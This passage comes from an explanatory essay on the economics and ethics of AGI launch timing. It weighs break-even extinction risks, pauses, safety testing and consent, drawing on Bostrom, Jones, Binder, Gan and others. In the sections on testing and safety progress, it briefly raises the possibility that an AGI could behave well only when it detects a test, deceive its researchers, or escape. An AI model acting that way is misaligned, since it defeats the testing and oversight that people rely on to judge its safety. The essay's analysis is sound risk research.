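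People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the flip wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom models this with a mild curve from health economics, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. Without discounting, that would lower the break-even risk only to about 93%.

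What he calls the "full cup" view is that years beyond about seventy add very little. He rejects it because a successful superintelligence might remove the illness, loneliness and bleak prospects that old age now brings. This is a good reply to someone who dislikes the thought of being frail for centuries. It is weaker against someone who thinks a life can be complete, and for that person most of the gain from 1,400 years disappears.

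The formula counts only death as failure. One participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A thousand years of that could be worse than dying, but the model gives every year of life a positive value. Bostrom stresses that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and says the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore plausibly be as high as 100% under his assumptions. That would require the survivors to live long, good lives under a misaligned system.

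### Whether such a gamble is acceptable

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader objected that the go/no-go model would then justify killing 97% of people with certainty so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. A 97% chance of extinction is arguably even worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could at least have children and continue the species.

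Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out the distribution of gains and the declining value of extra years. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology continue, even if the numbers are the same. This is a fair defence of the formula, but he writes in the paper's abstract that his models suggest "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is a stronger claim than saying that launching would raise life expectancy.

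In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He complains that Bostrom can disown its conclusions by saying they follow from only one perspective, even though Bostrom chose to publish that perspective now and leave the impersonal one for later. Häggström also objects that the analysis considers people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences and says nothing about their consent. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked.

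He offers no survey to support this guess, but his point about preferences is serious because it applies even if only existing people count. A father who would give up his own chance of living 1,400 years to make sure his daughter grows up is an existing person, so his preference counts. Bostrom argues that such concerns roughly cancel out, since people also love their ageing parents, who would benefit from an early launch. That may be right about families, but it does not work for the wish that humanity should continue, because nobody has the opposite wish.

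It is unclear how strongly people hold that wish. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that governments plan many decades or even centuries ahead for climate change and nuclear waste.

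Habryka also thinks that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on extremely small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The go/no-go model would reject a very small chance, since success must be at least 2.9% likely to make up for the 40 years of life at stake. But a medieval kingdom that followed the model would have accepted a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life against a 95% chance of human extinction, if it had faced that choice.

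Bostrom told his critics that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, though he would not endorse it as the whole truth. Using the model to work out what follows from that part is reasonable, but a politician who wants to act on the results would still have to argue that the other parts matter less.

### Growth against a yearly risk

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in which AI makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He admits that the risk figure is made up. He wants to find out how the best decision changes with the assumptions.

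In Jones's model, *T* years of AI use multiplies consumption per person by e^(0.1*T*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01*T*). For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the resulting level of consumption forever. Jones chooses the *T* that maximises the probability of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*), the utility people get from consumption *c*, with extinction counted as zero utility.

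Using the AI for one more year brings a 1% chance of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by 10%, which is worth 0.1 × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Another year is worthwhile as long as

0.01 × *u*(*c*) < 0.1 × *c* × *u*′(*c*), or equivalently *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < 10.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Since 6 is less than 10, people should start using the AI. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop when its value reaches 10.

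How long that takes depends on how quickly utility flattens out as consumption grows. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. If today's consumption is 1, utility is 6 + ln *c*, which is also the value of a year of life. For that value to reach 10, ln *c* must rise to 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. This takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. In this model, it is therefore optimal to take about a one-in-three risk of extinction to make everyone about 55 times richer.

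Economists describe the curvature of utility with a number called γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, utility in this example is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. The value of a year of life becomes 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%. People should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a total risk of about 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

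If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth 5 years of consumption. It is already worth 6, so they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Under that utility, doubling the estimated risk reduces the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction from AI that precisely, so the logarithmic version is a poor basis for a decision.

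### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also models a one-off risk in an economy that would grow by 2% a year without AI. If AI raised growth to 10%, the break-even risk would be 35% with almost logarithmic utility, 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3.

If γ is 2, making the AI even more productive raises the break-even risk surprisingly little. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the break-even risk would be only 7.1%. Infinite wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%, if people could never get richer without AI. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which halves the break-even risk. Tom Houlden (2024), who summarized and extended Jones's work, likewise found that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. With logarithmic utility, however, people should accept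 any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

Longer lives would justify much more risk than faster growth alone. If AI also halved the yearly risk of death, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the break-even risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary death are both measured in lost life, whereas extra wealth soon stops mattering much. Longer lives account for almost all of the 29%, since they would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did nothing for growth.

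On these assumptions, any defense of a 20% risk must therefore rely on medical gains that require AGI. If safer, narrower AI tools could also double life expectancy, people could have those gains without AGI, and the break-even risk for AGI would fall back to about 4%.

Much of the gap between these figures and Bostrom's 97% comes from the inputs. Jones discounts the future and assumes that lifespans only double. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and γ still at 2, his model gives a break-even risk of about 50%, close to the 44% that Bostrom's model gives with discounting. Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

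### What to spend on a lower risk

A risk below break-even can still be foolish to take if people could cheaply reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines how much a society should spend to reduce the risk, assuming that someone will develop advanced AI in any case.

Jones begins with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $10 million to avoid one death on average. US government agencies use figures of about $10 million or more. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spending that amount evenly over two decades would come to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person.

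That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were only 0.5%, they should still spend 8.3%.

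He also ran 10 million simulations in which these assumptions varied widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them, however, the best level was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. None of these calculations count future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive now nearly doubles the baseline figure, to 29.5%.

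For comparison, Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody has shown this was the right amount.

The least certain part of the argument is how far spending would reduce the risk. People know roughly what seat belts cost and how many deaths they prevent, but nobody has comparable figures for alignment research. The value of a statistical life also comes from decisions about small risks, and it cannot be applied unchanged to large ones. It implies that each person would pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk of death, which is more than most people have. The extrapolation to a 1% risk is less extreme, and the conclusion that people should spend at least 1% of GDP has a fair margin for error.

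### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about the value lost when technology arrives late. He now summarises the view as implying that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

If humanity could flourish for a billion years, delaying AGI by one year would lose about a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, or ten million years. That reduction would justify almost any delay that people might seriously consider, provided that the background risk of extinction during the wait doesn't cancel the gain.

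The acceptable risk can be quite different if the alternative is never building AGI. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of a long and good future without AGI, and a 99% chance if it launches AGI successfully. If *x* is the chance that the launch fails, launching improves humanity's prospects only if (1 − *x*) × 0.99 exceeds 0.90, so the break-even risk is about 9%. If the chance without AGI were only 50%, the break-even risk would be just under 50%. It could be higher still if a future without AGI would be much less valuable than one with it. On an impersonal view, there is therefore a strong case for making AGI safer before launching it, but not necessarily for a permanent ban.

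One result in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* seems to contradict this preference for safety, but it assumes that without AI, life expectancy would stay at 100 years forever. The result is for a planner who hardly discounts the future, with γ set to 2. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the break-even risk is 3.1%. If AI also halves the yearly risk of death, the break-even risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. But if ordinary medicine would double life expectancy within a few centuries anyway, AI would improve only a small part of a very long future, and the planner should accept much less risk.

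The impersonal argument can also require too much sacrifice. Häggström quotes a later paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Taken literally, this would let a government sacrifice millions of living people for a reduction in risk too small to detect. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians treating that claim as a guide to policy. Shulman and Thornley also object, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that democratic governments cannot base policy on the impersonal argument because it would require people now alive to bear extreme burdens. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

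Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When γ is 2, these estimates are close to or above the break-even risk for wealth alone, but well below the break-even risk for doubled lifespans. Except where noted, the table compares using the AI with never using it. The yearly-risk rows show the total risk that people should have taken by the time they stop.

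| Model | Assumption | Break-even or total accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 40 years become 1,400 | 97.1% |
| Life expectancy | The same, with life twice as good | 98.6% |
| Life expectancy | 40 years become 1,400, discounted at 3% a year | About 44% |
| Life expectancy | 40 years become 60 | 33.3% |
| Growth with a 1% yearly risk | Logarithmic utility | 33% |
| Growth with a 1% yearly risk | γ = 2 | 4% |
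| Growth with a 2% yearly risk | Logarithmic utility, or γ = 2 or 3 | 0% |
| Growth with a one-off risk | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% |
| Growth with a one-off risk | Infinite wealth, γ = 2 | 7.1% |
| Growth with a one-off risk | 10% growth and doubled lifespans, γ = 2 | 29% |
| Growth with a one-off risk | The same, if narrower AI would double lifespans anyway | About 4% |
| Impersonal view | Chance of a good future rises from 90% to 99% | About 9% |

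## Whether to build now or wait

Launching AGI now can be far better than never building it and still be a mistake, because people may be able to launch later at a lower risk. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, a successful launch turns 40 remaining years of life into 1,400. If a launch today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, it would give an expected 700 years, compared with 40 for never launching. But if five years of safety work would cut the risk to 30%, waiting would give about 870 years, even though about 12% of people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

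The best time to launch depends on how fast the risk falls and on what people lose while they wait.

### Binder's rule

Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021. As Bostrom describes it, the model weighs the background risk that builds up during a delay against the transition risk of launching.

Let *m* be the background risk per year and *p* the transition risk, which starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate of *k* a year. Things go well only if people survive until the launch and the launch succeeds. For a launch after *t* years, the probability of this is

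e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*), where *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the transition risk at a rate of *k* × *p* a year. It also exposes people to the background risk, which costs them *m* × (1 − *p*) a year, since they lose only the chance of success that they would otherwise have had. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

*kp* = *m*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

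Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year. If *m* counts ordinary deaths, it is about 2.5%, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. At first, waiting another year removes about 5 percentage points of transition risk and loses only 1.25 points to ordinary deaths. The best time to launch is therefore after about 9 years, when the risk has fallen to 20% and the gain and the loss are both 2 points.

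If *m* counts only the background risk of existential catastrophe, it might be 0.1%. Under the same formula, the launch would then come after about 39 years, at a risk of about 1%.

| Launch date | Chance that an average person now alive survives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 37% | 95% |

The 39-year wait is best for humanity, but for an average person alive today it is worse than launching immediately at a 50% risk. The technology is the same in both columns, so the gap comes entirely from whose loss is counted. A woman who dies of cancer in year 20 of the wait loses everything AGI could have given her, but humanity as a whole has lost one member and gained others.

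This simplification ignores the value of the years before the launch and gives everyone the same death rate. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would want to launch at once in this example, because *m*/(*m* + *k*) is then 50%. Bostrom likewise observes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. A government that fears destruction in a war also has more reason to want one. If it puts the chance of destruction at 1% a year and counts only its own survival, it should launch at a risk of 9%, about nine times the level that is best for humanity.

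The rule also justifies uncomfortably large risks when safety work achieves little. If *k* were 1% instead of 10%, the launch risk would be 9% for humanity and 71% for an average person, who should then accept the 50% risk immediately. If *k* were zero, people should take any gamble short of certain death, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone. That reasoning assumes that nobody can lower the background risk by other means. Vaccines and arms control might lower it, which would make waiting safer.

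### How long Bostrom's models say to wait

Bostrom adds the years that people live before the launch and the small risk of death that remains after it. Without discounting, launching is best once the transition risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are again the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the transition risk falls. If *m*₁ were zero, this would be Binder's rule. The table gives some of the resulting delays. Its last column applies the 3% discount rate.

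| Risk removed per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 99% initial risk | 50% initial risk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 35.5 years | 29.1 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |
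| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays tend to be modest fits the rows with progress of 10% a year or more, but not the rows above them. With progress of 1% a year and a 50% risk, an ordinary discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. This is because discounting shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants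 that better life sooner.

With a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 when life after the launch is twice as good and people discount at 3%. Risk aversion, which here means valuing extra years less when one already has many, raises it to 8.4 years.

Bostrom also gives the risk remaining at the best launch time in this risk-averse version. If safety research makes 10% progress a year, the remaining risk is about 21%, whether the initial risk was 50% or 99%. With 50% progress it is about 4%, and with 90% it is 1.3%. Once the initial risk is high enough to justify waiting, it mainly affects how long people wait, while the speed of safety research determines how much risk they finally accept. Someone who finds a 21% chance of extinction intolerable would have to reject the model's objective, because no plausible correction to the initial risk would change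 that figure much.

### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research might speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between its arrival and its large-scale deployment. During the pause, researchers could probe the system for failures, increase its abilities slowly and have it help with their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

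In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, and at 25% a year for the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

In Bostrom's model, if AGI arrived today with a 50% risk, a windfall of safety progress would cut the risk to about 26% over 1.3 years. Progress would then slow to 5% a year, so that would be the best time to launch. The best pause would be 3.6 months if the initial risk were 5%, and 6.3 years if it were 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of Bostrom's assumed phases of safety progress ends. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety research is moving quickly, but the estimate of months or a few years comes from the phase lengths he assumed.

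Bostrom's advice is to get to AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. With a 1.3-year pause, the launch would come after 6.3 years at a risk of about 20%. If people could have AGI immediately, the best plan in his model would be to do so and launch after 1.3 years at a risk of 26%. Hurrying adds six percentage points of risk and brings the benefits five years sooner. On an impersonal view this would be a terrible trade. It may also be a bad one for people now alive, since the calculation assumes that rushing to AGI doesn't make the system more dangerous or the windfall smaller.

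Ordinary medicine could remove much of the reason to hurry. If death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old's when AGI arrived, before anyone deployed it, the best pause at a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. If death rates doubled, perhaps because weaker AI systems had made war or bioweapons more likely, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

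An actual pause could also go wrong. Bostrom warns that it could push development towards less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban. Computing power could also build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends. His optimal pauses therefore assume more control over events than any government or company may have.

### Letting tests decide

A launch date fixed in advance can't reflect what people learn before it. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the new AGI's initial risk of causing a catastrophe, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment.

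Even one such test would be very informative. The seven risks average 50%. If a system passed a test before researchers had changed it, the average would fall to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would almost certainly have failed. If it failed, the average would rise to about 80%.

The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. In one scenario where AGI is available from the start, this policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was actually 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress later on, testing shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both are improvements in Bostrom's model because an earlier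 launch also has value.

The structure of this policy is sensible, but the tests in the model are better than any that researchers have for extinction risk. In the model, a system with a 99% risk passes only one test in a hundred, but a real system might pass every test by behaving well whenever it could tell it was being tested. Repeated passes would make people more confident without making them any safer. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

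### Learning from tests or from use

Economists have asked a related question about AI in general, which is whether society should adopt it slowly while finding out how harmful it is, or quickly in order to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour slow adoption. In their model, society learns about the risks of a new technology over time, and the best course is to adopt it gradually, usually starting slowly and accelerating later.

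Acemoglu and Lensman find, counterintuitively, that faster technological growth should lead to slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology does more harm if it turns out to be harmful, so it is more important to find out before adopting it. They note that many experts expect AI to fit this pattern, because both misuse and existential risks become more damaging as AI becomes more capable. Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too fast if they didn't bear all the damage. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it was disastrous for democracy.

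Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on an assumption about how people learn of AI's harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms simply because time passes, as if researchers could discover them all in a laboratory. If people can discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting.

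For example, suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3. The expected value of one period is 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2, so without any learning people should not use it. But suppose one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can stop if it is. Ignoring discounting, the next period is worth 0.6 on average, because there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless and they keep using it. The total is +0.4, so they should adopt it despite the expected loss in the first period. If they cannot stop, the second period is also worth −0.2, the total is −0.4, and full adoption is a mistake.

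Gans finds that even irreversible adoption can sometimes be worth starting on a small scale because people learn from it. His argument is strongest for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, which appear gradually and leave people alive to respond. But people can't learn from using an AGI if the first clear sign that it is dangerous is that it kills everyone. A supporter of fast adoption could still argue for releasing weaker systems early, since people may survive their failures and learn from them. This argument is good if people can withdraw those systems and weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones. If either condition is not met, the case for delay is stronger, provided that researchers learn something during the delay.

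### Nobody has measured safety progress

All the timing models depend on how quickly waiting makes AGI safer. Bostrom's rates are assumptions, and nobody has observed how fast extinction risk falls. There are reasons to expect safety to improve rapidly once AGI exists, since people usually find more faults in a machine they can inspect than in one they can only imagine. But an AGI might also deceive the people studying it or escape. Bostrom's models count only the danger from launching AGI, so they assume that an AGI adds no risk before it is deployed.

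The economist Li Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces danger. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan thinks this is a reason for optimism but that it doesn't give regulators a number they can use.

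Gan's central figure is that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year. He derived it from guesses about how far regulation could reduce the risk, made by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Bostrom assumes 2% to 10% a year in his slower phases. Under Binder's rule with ordinary deaths counted, launching would be justified at a risk of up to 33% if research removed 5% of the danger a year, but only up to about 2.4% at Gan's rate. There is little evidence for choosing between such rates, so a launch date calculated from any one of them deserves little confidence.

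### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling every month, and to delay each stage of AI development by no more than a set number of months so that a rival doesn't take the lead. A short delay is enough to keep the risk under the ceiling if research is productive, but if it is unproductive, the same ceiling could require years of delay and exceed the regulator's limit.

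In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system. The danger, which he takes to be a permanent loss of human control, comes both from running the current system and from each step to a more capable one. Slowing down therefore doesn't always reduce risk. If safety research achieves nothing, taking the same steps more slowly only gives each dangerous system more time to cause a catastrophe.

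Gan's numerical scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. The ceiling is 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

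Without any safety knowledge, running the last system would cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. That risk is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the central estimate of research productivity, this would take 17.2 months even if a laboratory used all its computing power for safety. If research were less than 57% as productive (17.2/30), it would take more than the available 30 months, and no rule could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

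The 57% figure is generous because it leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan therefore looks for a plan that works in practice. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The laboratory can keep both promises with this plan if research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

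At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the central estimate, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research would reduce that loss to 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the research more productive.

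The scenario also bears on Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, cuts the total risk from 75% to 15%. No later start does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. A pause starting in month 9 is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as AI advances. Even then it leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. But Gan's scenario starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so these results don't support pausing long before that.

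The plan's success depends partly on favourable assumptions. In the main scenario, early safety knowledge remains fully useful for later systems, the laboratory obeys the rules, and the danger ends when the 18-month development path is complete. If half that knowledge became useless along the way, the plan would require productivity more than twice the theoretical minimum, instead of 21% above it. The regulator would also need to measure the monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

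A monthly ceiling can also permit far more danger than it seems to. A risk that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed with no regulation. The safety plan's total risk is much lower because it keeps the monthly risk well below the ceiling for most of that time. Gan notes that a limit on the total risk over the whole period would control the danger directly, although the regulator would still have to fit the necessary research in before the deadline.

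## Why the comparison is more than a matter of preference

The launch date in the timing models depends on what a person values. One could conclude that the acceptable risk from AGI is a matter of taste, and that neither "1%" nor "50%" is a wrong answer.

### Savage and the consistent gambler

The best support for this view is the theory of subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage requires only that a person's choices be consistent when their results depend on facts she doesn't know. If she prefers launching AGI to waiting, and waiting to never building it, she must prefer launching to never building it. If she would launch after learning that a rival is close to AGI, and also after learning that no rival is close, she should launch if she doesn't know.

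Savage proved that if a person's choices meet these and a few more technical conditions, there is a probability *P* for each possible state of the world and a utility *u* for each result such that she always picks the act with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an act = sum over all states *s* of *P*(*s*) × *u*(result of the act in *s*).

Both *P* and *u* come from a person's own choices, and the theory has no further test of whether they are correct. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of a launch at 5% and thinks success would be three times as good as life without AGI. A launch is then worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to her, against 1 for never launching. A pessimist puts the risk at 40% and thinks success would be only one and a half times as good, so a launch is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to him. The optimist should launch and the pessimist should refuse. Even if he persuaded her that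 the risk is 40%, a launch would still be worth 1.8 to her, and neither would have made an error.

The view is partly right, because a person cannot calculate how much an extra century would be worth to her. But the theory describes one person choosing for herself, and even then it leaves less room for preference than it seems to.

### What evidence and behaviour rule out

Beliefs can be consistent and still absurd. Someone who has watched a coin land heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses could, with strange enough initial beliefs about coins, confidently expect tails next without breaking any of Savage's rules, but we would still call that a mistake.

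Beliefs about AGI are harder to check, but they too should change with evidence. Suppose a system that would cause a catastrophe is ten times as likely to try to sabotage a test as one that wouldn't. If a system does try, the odds that it would cause a catastrophe rise tenfold by Bayes's rule. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 9%, and someone who started at 50% to about 91%. They still disagree, but a person who accepts the tenfold figure and stays at 1% has made an error.

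A person's attitude to risk can also be checked against her other choices. The economist Matthew Rabin showed how strict this check can be in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose a person would turn down a coin flip that loses her $100 or wins her $110, however rich or poor she is. If her only reason is that extra money matters less to her the more she has, she must also turn down a flip that loses her $1,000 or wins her $1 billion. Hardly anyone would do that, so people who refuse the small bet must have some other reason.

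A similar check works for AGI. A woman with 40 years left might refuse a 1% risk of death in exchange for 1,400 years because extra years matter less to her the more she has. Bostrom values *T* years of life at *T*^(1 − γ) and sets γ to 0.26, so the value of each extra year declines only mildly. To refuse the 1% risk, she would need a γ of at least 0.997. She would then also prefer 20 certain years to 40 years with a 0.2% risk of dying today. That is roughly a 40-year-old American's ordinary risk of dying within a year, and very few people would give up half their remaining life to avoid it. The γ in Jones's growth models can be checked in the same way, against what people pay for safety.

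Her refusal could still be reasonable. She may be thinking of her children, or she may object to gambling with strangers' lives, and neither reason has much to do with how she values her own later years. She may also think that a life is complete at eighty, but many people who reach that age still seem to want more time. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more. Wanting another month at 80 is different from wanting another century at 200, so the study doesn't refute the idea of a complete life, but it is a reason to be cautious about guessing in middle age how ready one will be to die.

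### Consent to the operation

Bostrom's comparison of AGI to risky surgery leaves out consent. A patient may accept a 50% risk of dying in surgery, but the surgeon may not accept it for him. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would seriously wrong him, even if the operation was in his interest and went well. With AGI, the developer is the surgeon and the patients are about eight billion people, roughly two billion of them children. The optimist would take the gamble herself because of her figure of 2.85, but that figure is no reason for the pessimist to let her take it for him. People also generally tolerate much less risk from other people's choices than from their own.

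Nobody could get consent from everyone, because someone would refuse, and a rule that required unanimity would also stop people from building airports. Tacit consent doesn't help, because staying put counts as agreement only if people could leave without undue hardship, and they can't escape extinction by moving.

Developers could not easily buy consent either. At the American rate of $100,000 a person for a 1% risk of death, consent from the whole world would cost $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual economic output. People in poorer countries would probably accept less, but even a tenth of that sum is far more than any company could pay. Medicines developed by AGI could compensate people only if AGI turned out well, and they would be worth little to those who don't want them.

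Supporters of an early launch can also appeal to consent, because a man with terminal cancer has not consented to a ban on the technology that might cure him. If police kept a willing surgeon out of the operating theatre, we would say they had harmed the patient. This is a fair point, and anyone who proposes a ban owes that man an answer. The best answer is that if this operation fails, it kills everyone else in the hospital too, and no patient has a right to such an operation. Most people also think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. For example, a government that declines to pay for a cancer cure does something less bad than a factory that causes the cancer.

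These considerations show that a laboratory cannot justify the launch by pointing to its own probability estimates and values, though they leave open whether the launch should go ahead.

### A seventy-year-old and a twenty-year-old

A launch can be good for people on average and bad for many of them. Suppose that without a launch, Rosa, who is 70, would live 10 more years, and Tom, who is 20, would live 60. If a launch succeeds, each lives 80 more years, and if it fails, both die immediately. If the risk of failure is *x*, each can expect to live (1 − *x*) × 80 more years. That is more than Rosa's 10 years if *x* is below 87.5%, but more than Tom's 60 only if *x* is below 25%.

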